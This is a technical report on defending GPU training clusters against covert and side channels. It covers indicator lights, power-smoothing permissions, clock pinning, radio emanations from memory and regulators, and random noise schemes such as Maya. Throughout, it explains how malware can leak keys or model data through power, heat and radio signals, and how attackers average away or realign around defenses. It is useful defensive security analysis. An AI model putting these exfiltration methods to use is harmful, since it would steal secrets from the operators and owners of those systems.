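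Warning lights are harder to hold in one state, because they respond to the machine's condition as well as to commands. On NVIDIA's older S-class GPU enclosures, root could switch the indicator between green and amber, but the light also turned amber if a fan or temperature sensor failed or the unit got too hot. Malware without root could still try to trigger the light by overheating the unit. This would be a poor channel, because each signal would take minutes and would attract a technician.

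Activity lights on drives and network ports are the hardest to keep out of software's control. The hardware usually blinks them in response to data traffic, so any program that reads a file or sends a packet can affect them. A program with root access has further options, such as making the network driver blink a port's lights or dropping the connection. Removing root access blocks those commands but doesn't stop the blinking caused by traffic. On a busy training server, the network light may flicker almost constantly, which makes a message harder, but not impossible, to read.

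Some devices have a firmware setting that turns activity lights off, which stops the leak as long as malware can't turn them back on. Firmware could also slow the lights down, though this is much less effective. A light that updates once a second, and shows only whether there was any traffic in the past second, carries at most one bit per second, so a 256-bit key would take more than four minutes to leak. If the firmware can't turn the lights off, covering them with opaque tape or removing them works regardless of what the firmware does.

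### Who should control power smoothing?

Software can also change GPU power smoothing settings. On Blackwell and newer GPUs, turning smoothing on or off, choosing a profile and editing a profile all require root, according to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*. These smoothing profiles are separate from the workload power profiles that users can request from the scheduler. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* lists nvidia-smi and Redfish as ways to set the smoothing parameters on GB300 racks.

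Two parties can therefore have the same permission. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) describes the feature on the earlier GB200, where developers can program a profile in-band and the cloud provider can program one out-of-band. The paper is about protecting the electricity grid, and sharing control makes sense for that purpose because the developer knows the job and the provider knows the utility's limits. It makes less sense when the developer's server may be infected.

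Malware with root could turn smoothing off or use the power floor to send data. In NVIDIA's example, a 50 percent floor on a GPU with a 1,000-watt maximum keeps its power draw at 500 watts or more. Choukse and colleagues give 90 percent as the highest floor on the GB200. Switching between floors of 50 and 90 percent while a GPU with a 1,000-watt maximum waited for work would change its power draw by 400 watts, without the malware doing any computation.

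In a rented cluster, the provider should control these settings. Choukse and colleagues note that most virtual machines from large cloud providers have direct access to their GPUs, so a customer with root access inside the virtual machine may be able to run NVIDIA's privileged commands, as could any malware that gains root there. The provider also has to meet the utility's limits on how quickly power may change, which it can't guarantee if customers set their own ramp rates.

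Customers can fairly object that a badly chosen profile wastes energy or slows their training, and that they know their workload best. The provider could let the customer pick from a short list of approved profiles when a job starts. As with the scheduler's power profiles, a choice made once per job leaks only a few bits. Giving the provider this control also exposes little more about the customer, since the provider can already measure the current going into every rack.

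A company that owns its whole cluster can be stricter. Its facilities or security team can set one profile for fans, LEDs and power limits out-of-band, and people running training jobs don't need access to change it. Engineers can test other settings on servers that hold no secrets, then ask that team to update the approved profile.

NVIDIA's "admin override" suits both arrangements. An override for the power floor, the ramp rates or another smoothing parameter takes precedence over the active profile. The nvidia-smi manual shows how to read the overrides but lists no command for setting them, which suggests that NVIDIA intends administrators to set them from outside the server. But root can use nvidia-smi to turn smoothing off entirely, and an operator who relies on overrides should check what happens to them after that command.

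### A locked-down server

Suppose an operator closes every command route on a GPU server as far as the settings allow. Jobs run without root, and users can't choose a power profile through the scheduler. The BMC denies all IPMI commands from the host and holds the fans at one speed high enough for full load. The host can't reach the management network. Smoothing is on, with overrides for its floor and ramp rates.

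| Quantity | Malware running as an ordinary job | Malware with root on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | No control in normal running | No control in normal running |
| Identification light | No control | No control |
| Drive and network lights | Can blink them through data traffic | Can also blink some by command |
| GPU clock | Can shift it indirectly, through load and temperature | Can set it within the permitted range |
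| GPU power limit | No control | Can set it within the permitted range |
| Smoothing | No control | May be able to turn it off |
| Power draw | Can change it by working and idling | Can also change it under other users' jobs |

Once the operator has closed the local connection between the host and the BMC, malware on the host cannot change the BMC settings, even with root access. The GPU settings are protected only from malware that runs as an ordinary job without root.

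Unlike an ordinary job, malware with root can lower and raise a GPU's power limit to change how much power somebody else's training run draws, without running any heavy computation of its own. The operator has a reasonable chance of noticing, because training usually runs in step across all the GPUs, so one slow GPU delays the rest. NVIDIA's GPUs also count, in microseconds, how long a power limit has held down the clock. The operator should compare the limits with the approved values through the BMC, since root malware could falsify anything that monitoring software on the host reports.

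An ordinary program can still alternate between heavy work and idling, as the 2018 power-line malware did, and no access rule can forbid that. So permissions greatly slow data leaks through the fans but do little to slow leaks through the power line, where the current changes almost as soon as the workload does. The stronger reason to restrict the power settings is to keep malware from switching off the smoothing.

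## What does a pinned clock frequency hide, and what does it leave?

Pinning a chip's clock means locking it at one frequency. This hides changes in the chip's speed and removes some of the radio signals those changes cause. The current the chip draws still reveals how hard it is working. On some NVIDIA graphics cards, pinning even made the remaining radio signals easier to read.

### How a chip changes its clock

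A chip's clock is a regular electrical pulse that sets the pace of the chip's calculations. A faster clock needs a higher voltage, because transistors switch more slowly when the voltage is low. Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS) therefore adjusts the two together. When work arrives, the chip's power controller signals the regulator to raise the voltage, then speeds up the clock once the voltage has risen. When the work runs out, or the chip gets too hot or draws too much power, the controller slows the clock and then lowers the voltage.

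*TurboCC* (Kalmbach, Gottschlag and colleagues, 2020) reports that the controller on Intel's Haswell processors picks the highest allowed frequency once per millisecond. A GPU has separate clocks for its cores, which do the calculations, and for its memory. DVFS moves a GPU between a few performance levels, according to *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). Within one level, the core clock may still vary, while the memory clock usually stays the same.

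DVFS saves energy because of how switching power, the power a chip spends on flipping its transistors, depends on voltage and frequency:

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the circuits hold at a given voltage. V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α (alpha) is the average share of the circuits that switch on each clock tick. Cutting the voltage and the clock frequency by 20 percent each roughly halves the switching power, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.51.

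A listener can measure several effects of a change in clock and voltage. Programs take more or less time to finish. Radio waves from the chip's clocks and voltage regulator change in frequency or strength. The current changes almost immediately, and the temperature follows over seconds or minutes.

### Why a constant clock doesn't give constant power

Pinning the clock holds f constant, and the voltage usually stays close to constant too. But α still changes with the workload. Chips also stop sending clock pulses to idle circuits, which lowers α.

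An imaginary GPU draws a constant 100 watts, plus 600 watts of switching power when fully busy at its pinned frequency. While it waits for data, its activity falls to a fifth of the maximum, so it draws 100 + 120 = 220 watts. Its power swings by 480 watts between waiting and working. If DVFS could cut the clock and voltage by 30 percent during each wait, the GPU would draw about 141 watts then, and the swing would grow to about 559 watts.

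In this example, pinning shrinks the swing by 14 percent. Signal power is proportional to the square of the swing, so the signal power S in the Shannon–Hartley formula falls by about 26 percent. If the signal had 100 times the power of the noise before pinning, the maximum leak rate falls by less than 7 percent. Pinning the clock is therefore a weak defense against anyone who can measure the current.

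Real workloads vary enough in activity for an outsider to recognize them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200, a data-center GPU. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished AI training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, on models that weren't in its training data. Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights. The GPU draws less power during this step, probably because memory speed limits it. A pinned core clock wouldn't remove the dip, since the cores would still spend the step waiting for memory.

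The magnetic field around the cable reveals more. Maia, Xiao and colleagues used it in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022) to recover the full architectures of 64 neural networks running on a GPU, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024).

Heat also follows power, so pinning the clock leaves thermal channels open. In BitWhisper, a 2015 experiment, Guri's group sent data between two neighboring computers by heating one and reading the temperature sensors of the other. The rate was at most 8 bits per hour, so a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours. Malware could still produce that heat at a fixed frequency by alternating heavy computation with idle periods.

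### Programs that time the clock

Pinning is more effective against programs that signal to each other on the same processor. Intel's Turbo Boost raises the clock speed when few cores are active. On the eight-core server chip that Kalmbach and colleagues used, the clock ran at 3.0 gigahertz with one or two active cores, 2.7 with three or four, and 2.1 with five or more. Their sending program changed the clock speed by activating and resting several cores at once, and a receiving program on another core measured the speed by timing its own work.

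The channel carried 61 bits per second on an otherwise idle machine, 43 with a quarter of the processor busy, and 12 with three-eighths busy. Between two virtual machines on the same chip, it carried about 11. The receiver has to run on the same chip, so this channel doesn't cross an air gap by itself. It matters when a program that holds a secret shares a processor with one that can reach a network.

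Kalmbach and colleagues measured how preventing these clock changes affects speed and power use. Turning Turbo Boost off slowed a set of standard test programs by 23 percent on average. Keeping the cores out of deep sleep, which holds the clock at its lowest turbo frequency, slowed the programs by only 5 percent but raised the idle processor's power use by almost 60 percent. Either measure should close the channel, because the receiver detects only the clock frequency. A fully busy server is already largely protected, because with more than four cores active, the tested chip was at its lowest turbo frequency and extra work didn't lower it further.

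A related channel may still work when the clock frequency is pinned. Intel processors briefly slow execution while they adjust voltage and frequency for instructions that need unusually large amounts of power. In *IChannels*, Haj-Yahya, Orosa and colleagues (2021) used these slowdowns to send data between programs, with more than 24 times the capacity of earlier power-management channels. The slowdowns will continue at a pinned frequency if the processor still adjusts its voltage for such instructions. To prevent them, an operator would have to hold the voltage steady too.

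Malware can leak data more easily if it can set the clock directly. *DVFS as a Security Failure of TrustZone-enabled Heterogeneous SoC* (2019) describes malicious code in the driver that controls a chip's frequency. The code varied the clock frequency to encode secret data, and a probe outside the chip picked up the resulting electromagnetic signal. Pinning the clock prevents this only if the malware can't unpin it, and malware with root access can do so on NVIDIA's GPUs.

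### The radio signal from a voltage regulator

*A New Side-Channel Vulnerability on Modern Computers by Exploiting Electromagnetic Emanations* (Sehatbakhsh, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) reports the strongest test of pinning on ordinary processors. The researchers studied laptop voltage regulators, which emit radio waves as they deliver current in hundreds of thousands of bursts per second. When the processor goes idle, the regulator skips many bursts, which weakens the radio signal.

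A program without administrator rights could therefore send data by alternating between computing and idling. Across six laptops, the highest rate was 3,700 bits per second, with a receiver 10 centimeters away. A larger antenna received 1,110 bits per second from one of the laptops at 2.5 meters, fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second. Through a 35-centimeter wall, the rate was 821 bits per second.

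Sehatbakhsh and colleagues then switched off two kinds of Intel power management, P-states and C-states, in the laptop's startup settings. P-states are combinations of voltage and frequency that the processor uses while working. C-states are idle levels in which parts of the chip stop or lose power.

Disabling only the P-states, which is close to pinning the clock, did not remove the radio signal or change its data rate, because the processor could still enter idle states and the regulator still responded. Disabling only the C-states did not remove the signal either, because the processor could still lower its voltage and frequency when it had little to do. With both disabled, the signal became stronger but stayed on continuously, whatever the program did.

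Pinning the clock stopped this covert channel only when the processor's idle states were also disabled. Disabling them wastes a lot of energy, because the operating system then fills idle time with a loop of useless instructions. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues recommend disabling both frequency and idle states only briefly, during very sensitive calculations.

Some information probably still leaks with both disabled. Earlier research found that different kinds of processor activity slightly change the strength of a regulator's radio signal. A sensitive receiver might use those changes to distinguish light work from heavy work, though much less clearly than it could distinguish work from rest.

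### Why pinning backfired on a graphics card

Zhan and colleagues tested six desktop graphics cards from AMD and NVIDIA. They could hardly detect the core clocks by radio, but they picked up the memory clocks from as far as six meters away, the longest distance their office allowed. Whenever DVFS changed the performance level, a signal appeared or disappeared at the frequency of the memory clock, and the pattern of these changes revealed what the computer was doing.

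Researchers measured the leak by trying to identify which of 50 websites a browser was opening. On an NVIDIA RTX 3060 running Windows, with the antenna half a meter to a meter away, they were right 63.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 2 percent of the time.

When Zhan and colleagues fixed the card at its highest performance level, the accuracy rose to 89.1 percent. The old signal stopped changing, but a new one appeared whose strength varied with the amount of data going to and from memory. They didn't know exactly which component produced it. They suggest that it gave better results because it carried more detail. The old signal showed when the card changed level, while the new one also showed what the memory was doing during each task.

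The new signal was also faster. On the RTX 3060, keystrokes could be distinguished 30 milliseconds apart with DVFS on and 20 milliseconds apart with the level fixed. This was a side channel, but it gives a rough idea of how fast malware could send data deliberately. At one bit per interval, sending a 256-bit key would take about 8 seconds with DVFS on and 5 seconds with the level fixed.

This result may not carry over to a training cluster. Zhan and colleagues found the new signal on all three NVIDIA cards they tested but on none of the three AMD cards. All six cards had memory chips on the circuit board around the processor, whereas data-center GPUs such as the H200 have memory inside the processor's package and may radiate differently. Web browsing also makes a GPU change frequency and voltage levels often, while training keeps it busy most of the time. DVFS would probably reveal less about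 training than about browsing, so pinning the clock would hide less.

Zhan and colleagues also suggested making DVFS less sensitive to small changes in workload. Short tasks would then not change the clock frequency, much as a slow fan curve hides short bursts of heat. This would waste energy, because the GPU would stay at a high DVFS level after the work had ended. *EMMasker*, by Aldeen, Liang and colleagues, instead adds random work to disguise web browsing.

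### Reading AI models by radio

Memory traffic can also reveal the design of an AI model. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, recorded radio signals from five consumer NVIDIA cards while they ran neural networks. They trained a second network to reconstruct a model's architecture from the recordings and tested it on 260 architectures it had not seen in training. It correctly identified the type of layer 97.6 percent of the time and 94 percent of the layers' settings. The attack worked from up to six meters away and through walls.

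The radio signals became stronger and weaker as the model read and wrote memory. This didn't require the clock to change frequency, so pinning it probably wouldn't stop the attack. The attack recovers the model's architecture but not its weights. Knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a similar model and use it to find inputs that cause errors in the original.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to recover a neural network's weights. In one experiment, the researchers set the core clock of NVIDIA's small Jetson Orin Nano computer to 920 megahertz and placed a probe just above the chip. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image-recognition network. This typically took around 100,000 recordings, compared with millions in earlier work on a slower clock.

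A fixed frequency didn't prevent that attack and may have made it easier. The attacker has to line up thousands of recordings of the same calculation, which is simpler when the calculation always runs at the same speed. A randomly varying clock would make this harder, at least for attackers who can't correct for the variation.

In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues let the clock of an RTX 4090 change freely and put an antenna one meter away, behind glass. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and targeted one weight in each of three parts of its first layer. They assumed they already knew the seven weights before each target. After two million recordings, the correct values for the three targets ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates. They say this is evidence that weights leak at a distance, but that the attack isn't yet practical.

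With a larger workload, monitoring tools showed that the clock had risen from 2,565 to 2,865 megahertz, but the antenna picked up almost nothing at 2,865, and the weights still leaked at 2,565. The reported frequency may not show where the leak is, so an operator who wants to know whether a pinned clock has changed the radio leak should measure the radio signal.

Horvath and colleagues didn't compare a pinned clock with a free one on the same chip, so they can't say how much pinning helps or hurts. They expect metal shielding to stop the leak at a distance, though the shielding has to be good. Zhan and colleagues taped shielding fabric to a computer's case, which defeated a simple analysis of the signal but not a more sophisticated one.

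### Which settings need to stay fixed?

An operator may need to control the core clock, the memory clock, the voltage and the idle states separately. The table shows what each control hides, assuming the chip stays within its power and temperature limits.

| What stays fixed | What it hides | What can still leak | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core clock | Changes in speed that other programs can time | Activity, through current, heat and the regulator's radio signal | Disabling P-states alone left the regulator channel open |
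| Memory clock | Radio signals that appear and disappear as the clock changes | Memory traffic, by radio | Accuracy rose from 63.9 to 89.1 percent on one NVIDIA card |
| Voltage | Slowdowns during voltage changes | Activity, through current and heat | Inferred from how the slowdowns arise |
| Idle states, with P-states also disabled | The strong contrast between work and rest in the regulator's signal | Smaller differences between light and heavy work | The regulator's signal stayed on continuously |

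The NVIDIA test fixed the card's whole performance level, so it doesn't show what would happen if an operator pinned only the memory clock. The NVIDIA locks described earlier set clock frequencies, while the GPU's own controller still sets the voltage. The idle-state results come from laptop processors, and a GPU may manage its idle circuits differently.

For a training cluster, pinning the core clock is worthwhile mainly to stop programs from signaling through changes in clock speed. It does little to hide changes in current. Disabling idle states would waste a lot of energy, and the current would still vary as ordinary training moved between heavy calculation and lighter work.

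### When a GPU leaves its pinned clock

A clock lock doesn't override the GPU's power and temperature limits. If a workload would exceed either limit, the controller can't change the workload's activity, so it reduces power by lowering the clock and the voltage.

Suppose the imaginary GPU from earlier has a power limit of 600 watts. At full activity and its pinned frequency, it would draw 700 watts, of which 600 are switching power and 100 don't depend on activity. The controller has to cut the switching power to 500 watts. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock, reducing both by 6 percent is enough. Malware could then move the clock up and down by switching between heavy and light calculations, even though the operator had locked the clock.

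At the limit, the clock frequency can depend on the data being processed. In *Hot Pixels* (2023), a malicious web page gave the graphics processor so much work that it slowed down, by an amount that depended on the color of the pixels it was processing. By timing the work, the page could reconstruct images from other websites and parts of the user's browsing history. Hertzbleed, a 2022 attack on Intel and AMD processors, similarly turned differences in power into differences in timing that another computer could measure over a network. Code that always takes the same number of clock cycles doesn't prevent such leaks, because the length of each cycle changes.

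The operator can avoid this by pinning the clock low enough that the heaviest sustained workload stays within both limits, even in a warm room. In the example, that is about 6 percent below the original frequency. The main loss of throughput is that lighter workloads run more slowly than they could.

The power limit needs protection as well, because malware that can lower it can force the GPU off its pinned clock without touching the clock lock. For the same reason, an operator who lowers the limit to save electricity has to recheck the pinned frequency. The operator can do this with NVIDIA's counters of how long a power limit has held down the clock. If the power counter rises during a test with the heaviest workload, the pinned frequency is too high for that limit.

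## Does adding random noise to clocks and power work better than holding them steady?

Adding random noise usually doesn't work better than holding clocks and power steady. Noise slows a leak, but a receiver can average it out over time, while a truly constant quantity carries no message. An operator can hold a clock frequency nearly constant, so locking it is better than randomizing it, as with fan speed. Power is harder to hold steady because a chip's power draw changes with its workload. In tests on ordinary processors, steering the power along a random path hid more than either plain noise or a constant target.

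### How a receiver averages noise away

Suppose malware on a GPU sends a 1 by drawing 10 extra watts and a 0 by drawing none. To hide the signal, the firmware burns a random amount of extra power and picks a new amount 1,000 times a second. This noise averages 200 watts with a standard deviation of 100 watts, so it is between 100 and 300 watts about two-thirds of the time.

A receiver on the GPU's power cable that measures each bit once will get almost half the bits wrong. If it measures each bit N times and averages the results, the signal stays at 10 watts, but the noise partly cancels and its standard deviation falls to 100/√N watts. The signal-to-noise ratio is the square of the signal divided by the square of that standard deviation, so it rises N-fold.

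| Measurements per bit | Noise left after averaging | Wrong bits | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 watts | 48 percent | 0.26 seconds |
| 100 | 10 watts | 31 percent | 26 seconds |
| 1,000 | 3.2 watts | 6 percent | 4 minutes |
| 10,000 | 1 watt | 3 in 10 million | 43 minutes |

The noise slows the leak by a factor of about 10,000, but the key still leaks in under an hour. Doubling the noise would only quadruple that time, to just under three hours, and would double the average power it wastes, from 200 to 400 watts.

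The sender in a covert channel provides the repetitions by holding or repeating each bit, while in a side channel they often come from the workload itself. For example, training runs nearly the same step many thousands of times, so a listener can line up the recordings and average them.

The noise also has to change about as fast as the signal. If the firmware picked a new amount of noise only once a second, malware could send hundreds of bits between changes, and the receiver could cancel the noise by comparing each measurement with the one before it.

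In *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection*, Das, Maity and colleagues (2017) worked out how much extra current it takes to protect a small encryption circuit with noise. Without protection, part of the key could be recovered within 1,000 power measurements. Hiding the key from an attacker with 50,000 measurements took about 70 milliamps of extra current, while the circuit itself used only 19 milliamps.

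They then put a regulator between the circuit and its supply, which shrank the variations that revealed the key by a factor of more than 400. After that, about 1 milliamp of noise was enough to hide the key from an attacker with 50,000 measurements. Together, the regulator and noise used less than a tenth of the extra power that noise alone had required. Similarly, in the GPU example, if something first shrank the 10-watt signal to 0.1 watts, 1 watt of noise would hide it as well as 100 watts did before. Noise is therefore most useful as an addition to smoothing.

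### Why constant power is out of reach

If a GPU's power never changed, S in the capacity formula would be zero, and no amount of averaging would recover anything. But a controller can correct a change in power only after measuring it. When a program goes from waiting to computing, the GPU's power jumps, and anyone measuring the current can see the jump until the controller slows the chip or cuts some filler work. The correction is also late when the program goes back to waiting, so a brief spike or dip marks each change in activity.

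Some circuits avoid the delay by switching the same number of transistors whatever the data, which the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) calls balanced logic. This has high overhead. Das and colleagues cite a balanced encryption circuit that used four times the power and three times the chip area and ran at a quarter of the speed, and its key could still be recovered after about 21,000 measurements. Their own regulator also leaks a little information. It draws a steady current slightly above the circuit's average and burns off the excess, but no real current source is perfectly steady, so a change of milliamps in the circuit appears as a change of a few microamps in the supply.

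*ARMOR-IMC* (2026) describes both approaches on an experimental AI chip that computes inside its memory. The designers first added a calculated amount of power for each input so that every input used the same total. They then switched to adding a new random amount on each run so that an attacker would not see a repeatable pattern. But an attacker who can run one input many times can still average out the random amounts if their average is the same for every input.

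### Maya: following a random target

A controller that can't keep power constant can still make it follow a pattern unrelated to the program. Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues proposed this in *Maya* (2019) and published fuller tests in 2021. Maya sets a target for the processor's power, keeps changing it at random, and continually adjusts the machine to match.

The tested version ran as privileged software on three Intel machines. Every 20 milliseconds, it read the processor's power from built-in energy counters and adjusted three settings: the clock frequency, in steps of 0.1 gigahertz; forced idleness, from 0 to 48 percent of the processor's time; and the intensity of a "balloon" program that burns power on useless arithmetic, from 0 to 100 percent.

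Simply correcting the latest error would leave Maya a step behind, as with constant power. It therefore uses a standard method from control engineering:

Action = C × State + D × Error

Next state = A × State + B × Error

The error is the gap between the target and the measured power. The state is a list of 11 numbers that summarizes how the machine has responded so far. Pothukuchi and colleagues derived the tables of constants A, B, C and D by running four programs while varying the settings and recording how the power changed. The controller can therefore partly predict the effect of an adjustment. They designed it to keep power within about 10 percent of the target.

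The target follows this formula, where T is the time:

Target = Offset + Amplitude × sin(2πT / Period) + Noise

Maya randomly picks the offset, the amplitude and period of the sine wave, and the average and spread of the noise, and it picks new values every 0.12 to 2.4 seconds. The changing offset imitates a program moving between phases of work, the sine wave imitates the regular rhythm of its loops, and the noise covers the frequencies in between. The target always stays below the chip's thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that the chip and its cooling can handle. The wave never exceeds 25 cycles per second, because the controller takes only 50 measurements per second.

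Pothukuchi and colleagues tested three attacks that used neural networks to infer a computer's activity from its power use. The first was meant to identify which of 11 programs a desktop was running, and the second which of four videos a server was encoding. Both read the energy counters. The third used a meter on the electrical outlet to record another desktop's power, and was meant to identify which of seven web pages the browser was loading. The researchers trained each network on recordings made with the defense on, so the attacks were already adapted to it.

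For comparison, they also tried changing the same three settings at random without a target and using Maya's controller with a constant target. The table shows how often the network was right.

| Attack | Blind guessing | Random settings | Constant target | Random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 programs | 9% | 94% | 62% | 14% |
| 4 videos | 25% | 72% | 90% | 24% |
| 7 web pages | 14% | 51% | 40% | 10% |

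Random settings did badly because the program's own activity still affected the power. For instance, lowering the clock cuts power more when a program is calculating than when it is waiting for memory, and the network learned to detect the difference. A constant target did better for programs and web pages but worse for videos, because the spikes that distinguish one video from another stood out when everything else was flat.

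With the random target, the accuracy of all three attacks fell close to that of guessing. The 14 percent accuracy in identifying programs probably doesn't reflect a real leak, since a network given only the random targets, which contain no information about the program, scored 12 percent.

In the 2019 tests, how well a constant target hid the running program depended on the attacker's training. A network trained on unprotected recordings identified which of eight programs was running only 12 percent of the time, about as often as blind guessing. After retraining on protected recordings, it was right 67 percent of the time. Against a random target, the retrained network was right only 20 percent of the time.

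Averaging doesn't easily defeat Maya either. When Pothukuchi and colleagues averaged 1,000 recordings of each program, random settings left clear differences between programs, while Maya's random target left almost none. With plain noise, the average converges on the program's own power, whereas Maya makes it converge on the average target, which is the same for every program. The controller's tracking errors still carry traces of the program, and an attacker with far more recordings might extract something from them. Maya in effect shrinks the signal and then hides the remainder, as Das and colleagues did with their regulator.

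The strongest evidence on covert channels comes from another research group's test, described by Pothukuchi and colleagues. The group sent data between computers 90 feet apart through a building's electrical wiring, at one bit every 33 milliseconds. Running Maya on the sending side, where it adjusted the power every 40 milliseconds, stopped the channel.

Sampling the power every 2 milliseconds didn't help an attacker identify programs, because the differences between programs last much longer than that. But malware can choose how fast it changes the load. The 2018 power-line malware switched the load thousands of times a second, which is too fast for a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds to follow. Pothukuchi and colleagues say that hiding microsecond signals, such as those that reveal encryption keys, would take a hardware controller that responds within about 10 nanoseconds.

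Maya slowed programs by 47 percent on average and lowered power by 29 percent, so the total energy per program hardly changed. The constant target more than doubled running times because it held the processor below full power all the time, while the random target sometimes let programs run at high power.

Pothukuchi and colleagues suggest reducing the slowdown by switching Maya on only for sensitive work. That makes sense against a side channel, but covert malware could wait until Maya was off. They also assume that nobody has compromised the software running Maya. Malware with root access could stop Maya, so a firmware version, which they consider feasible, would suit an air-gapped cluster better. All the tested machines used ordinary processors, and a GPU may respond differently to the same three settings.

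### Can an attacker undo a random clock?

Random frequency scaling makes a chip switch between clock speeds at unpredictable moments. It is meant to protect encryption keys by making power recordings of the same calculation hard to align. The attack on the Jetson's weights also needed this alignment. *The Impact of Run-Time Variability on Side-Channel Attacks Targeting FPGAs* (2024) found that random frequency scaling was the most effective way to misalign recordings, and that a wider range of frequencies worked better.

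The weakness of a random clock is that the power recording also reveals its speed. *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), a survey, describes a 2007 analysis that recovered the random frequencies from simulated power recordings. An attacker who knows the speed at each moment can stretch or squeeze the recording until every step lines up again.

Galli, Lattari and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Learning-Assisted Template Attack Against Dynamic Frequency Scaling Countermeasures*, automated the realignment of recordings made under a random clock. Their neural network labels each stretch of a recording with its clock frequency, and a second program rescales the stretches to a common speed, after which an ordinary key-recovery attack works. On a small processor running the AES encryption standard, the attack ranked the correct key first, even though the random clock had shifted the recordings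 by an average of about 64,500 samples. The attacker needs a copy of the device to train on, which is realistic for commercial hardware.

Adding more frequencies may not be enough to protect the key. Galli and colleagues cite a design that changed its clock speed at every encryption, choosing from 219,000 possible frequencies. A standard statistical attack failed even with 5 million recordings, but a neural network recovered 13 of the key's 16 bytes. Commercial chips typically offer far fewer frequencies.

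Randomizing the clock does even less to stop malware that sends data by varying the processor's power draw. If the malware holds each bit for a second, the receiver doesn't have to align recordings to the microsecond, and the processor still draws more power when it works than when it idles. Fixing the clock speed removes the signal between programs that communicate through changes in that speed, whereas randomizing it only adds noise that the receiver can average away.

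Many computers already vary their clocks slightly to comply with radio emission rules. In spread-spectrum clocking, the frequency rises and falls by around half a percent, typically about 30,000 times a second, which spreads the clock's radio signal over a wider band. The signal's total energy stays the same, and the variation is regular, so a receiver that tracks it can undo the spreading. Spread-spectrum clocking also has little effect on current. For the imaginary GPU in the previous section, half a percent of the 600 watts of switching power is 3 watts, compared with a 480-watt swing between waiting and working.

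### Noise in Intel's energy counters

Intel processors report their energy use through counters that software can read, the same ones that Maya used. In 2020, the PLATYPUS attack showed that a program could use these counters to steal secrets from other software on the same processor, without a probe or physical access.

Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes two responses by the company. A Linux update let only root read the counters. A processor firmware update also disguised the readings in case an attacker had root access and was targeting an enclave, a protected area meant to keep secrets even from root. The firmware first replaced measured energy with an estimate based on the chip's activity, which could be off by as much as 50 percent. In 2021 Intel switched from the estimate to random noise and changes in how often the readings update.

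In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one piece of data and 171 joules with another. With the noise on, the counter may read anything from 165 to 185 joules in either case.

Averaging reduces this noise too. Intel found that the noise changed power readings by 5 to 15 percent over a tenth of a second, but typically by less than 2 percent over a full second. Independent noise would shrink about threefold over an interval ten times as long, so the drop is roughly what averaging predicts, or slightly more. Administrators need accurate long-run readings to manage power, but those readings also help a patient attacker. In 2024 Intel revised the method for its server processors so that the noise grows with the chip's power.

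This noise protects only the counter. The processor draws the same power as before, so a clamp on the cable, a meter at the outlet or a radio antenna picks up the same signal. The chip's power controller also keeps using the true values, so the noise doesn't affect attacks such as Hertzbleed, which time how the clock responds to power.

Software can turn Intel's noise on but can't turn it off until the processor restarts, so malware that gains root later can't remove it. The same design would also suit NVIDIA's clock lock and power limit.

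The noise could interfere with a defense like Maya, because a controller that relies on noisy readings would follow its target less accurately. Firmware that can read the true values would avoid this problem.

### From one GPU to ten thousand

In a cluster, random noise from different GPUs partly cancels. If N GPUs each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 watts, their combined noise has a standard deviation of 100 × √N watts. If malware inside a training job makes each GPU draw 10 extra watts at the same moment, the combined signal is 10 × N watts.

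With 10,000 GPUs, the noise comes to 10 kilowatts and the signal to 100 kilowatts. The signal is therefore ten times the noise at the cable that feeds the whole cluster, up from a tenth of the noise on a single GPU. Combining 10,000 GPUs improves this ratio as much as averaging 10,000 measurements from one GPU, but without the wait. A 256-bit key that took 43 minutes to leak from one GPU leaks from the cluster in about a quarter of a second, assuming nothing along the power path filters the signal.

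Independent noise works much better when only one GPU is infected. At the main cable, that GPU's 10-watt signal would be mixed with 10 kilowatts of noise, so leaking the key would take about ten months. An attacker with access to the GPU's own cable would still need only 43 minutes.

If every GPU used the same noise sequence, their power draw would rise and fall together. The noise would then not cancel, and it would grow in proportion to N, as the signal does. As a compromise, an operator could give each group of GPUs its own sequence. The table uses the same example, with a signal of 100 kilowatts in every case.

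| Noise sequences | Noise in the total power | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one for each GPU | 10 kilowatts | 0.26 seconds |
| One for each group of 100 GPUs | 100 kilowatts | 26 seconds |
| One for all 10,000 GPUs | 1,000 kilowatts | 43 minutes |

Every row uses an average of 2 megawatts of extra power, so the shared sequence hides far more for the same power. It might also disrupt training less if the noise comes partly from slowing the chips, because GPUs that slow down together don't wait for one another.

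But a shared sequence is easier to defeat. Anyone who steals the secret number that generates it can calculate the noise for the whole cluster and subtract it. An attacker who taps the cables of two racks may not even need the secret, because subtracting one rack's power from the other's cancels the shared noise. If malware is sending its message from only one of those racks, the attacker can then read it clearly. If each group has its own sequence, stealing one secret exposes only that group, and comparing two racks helps only if they belong to the same group.

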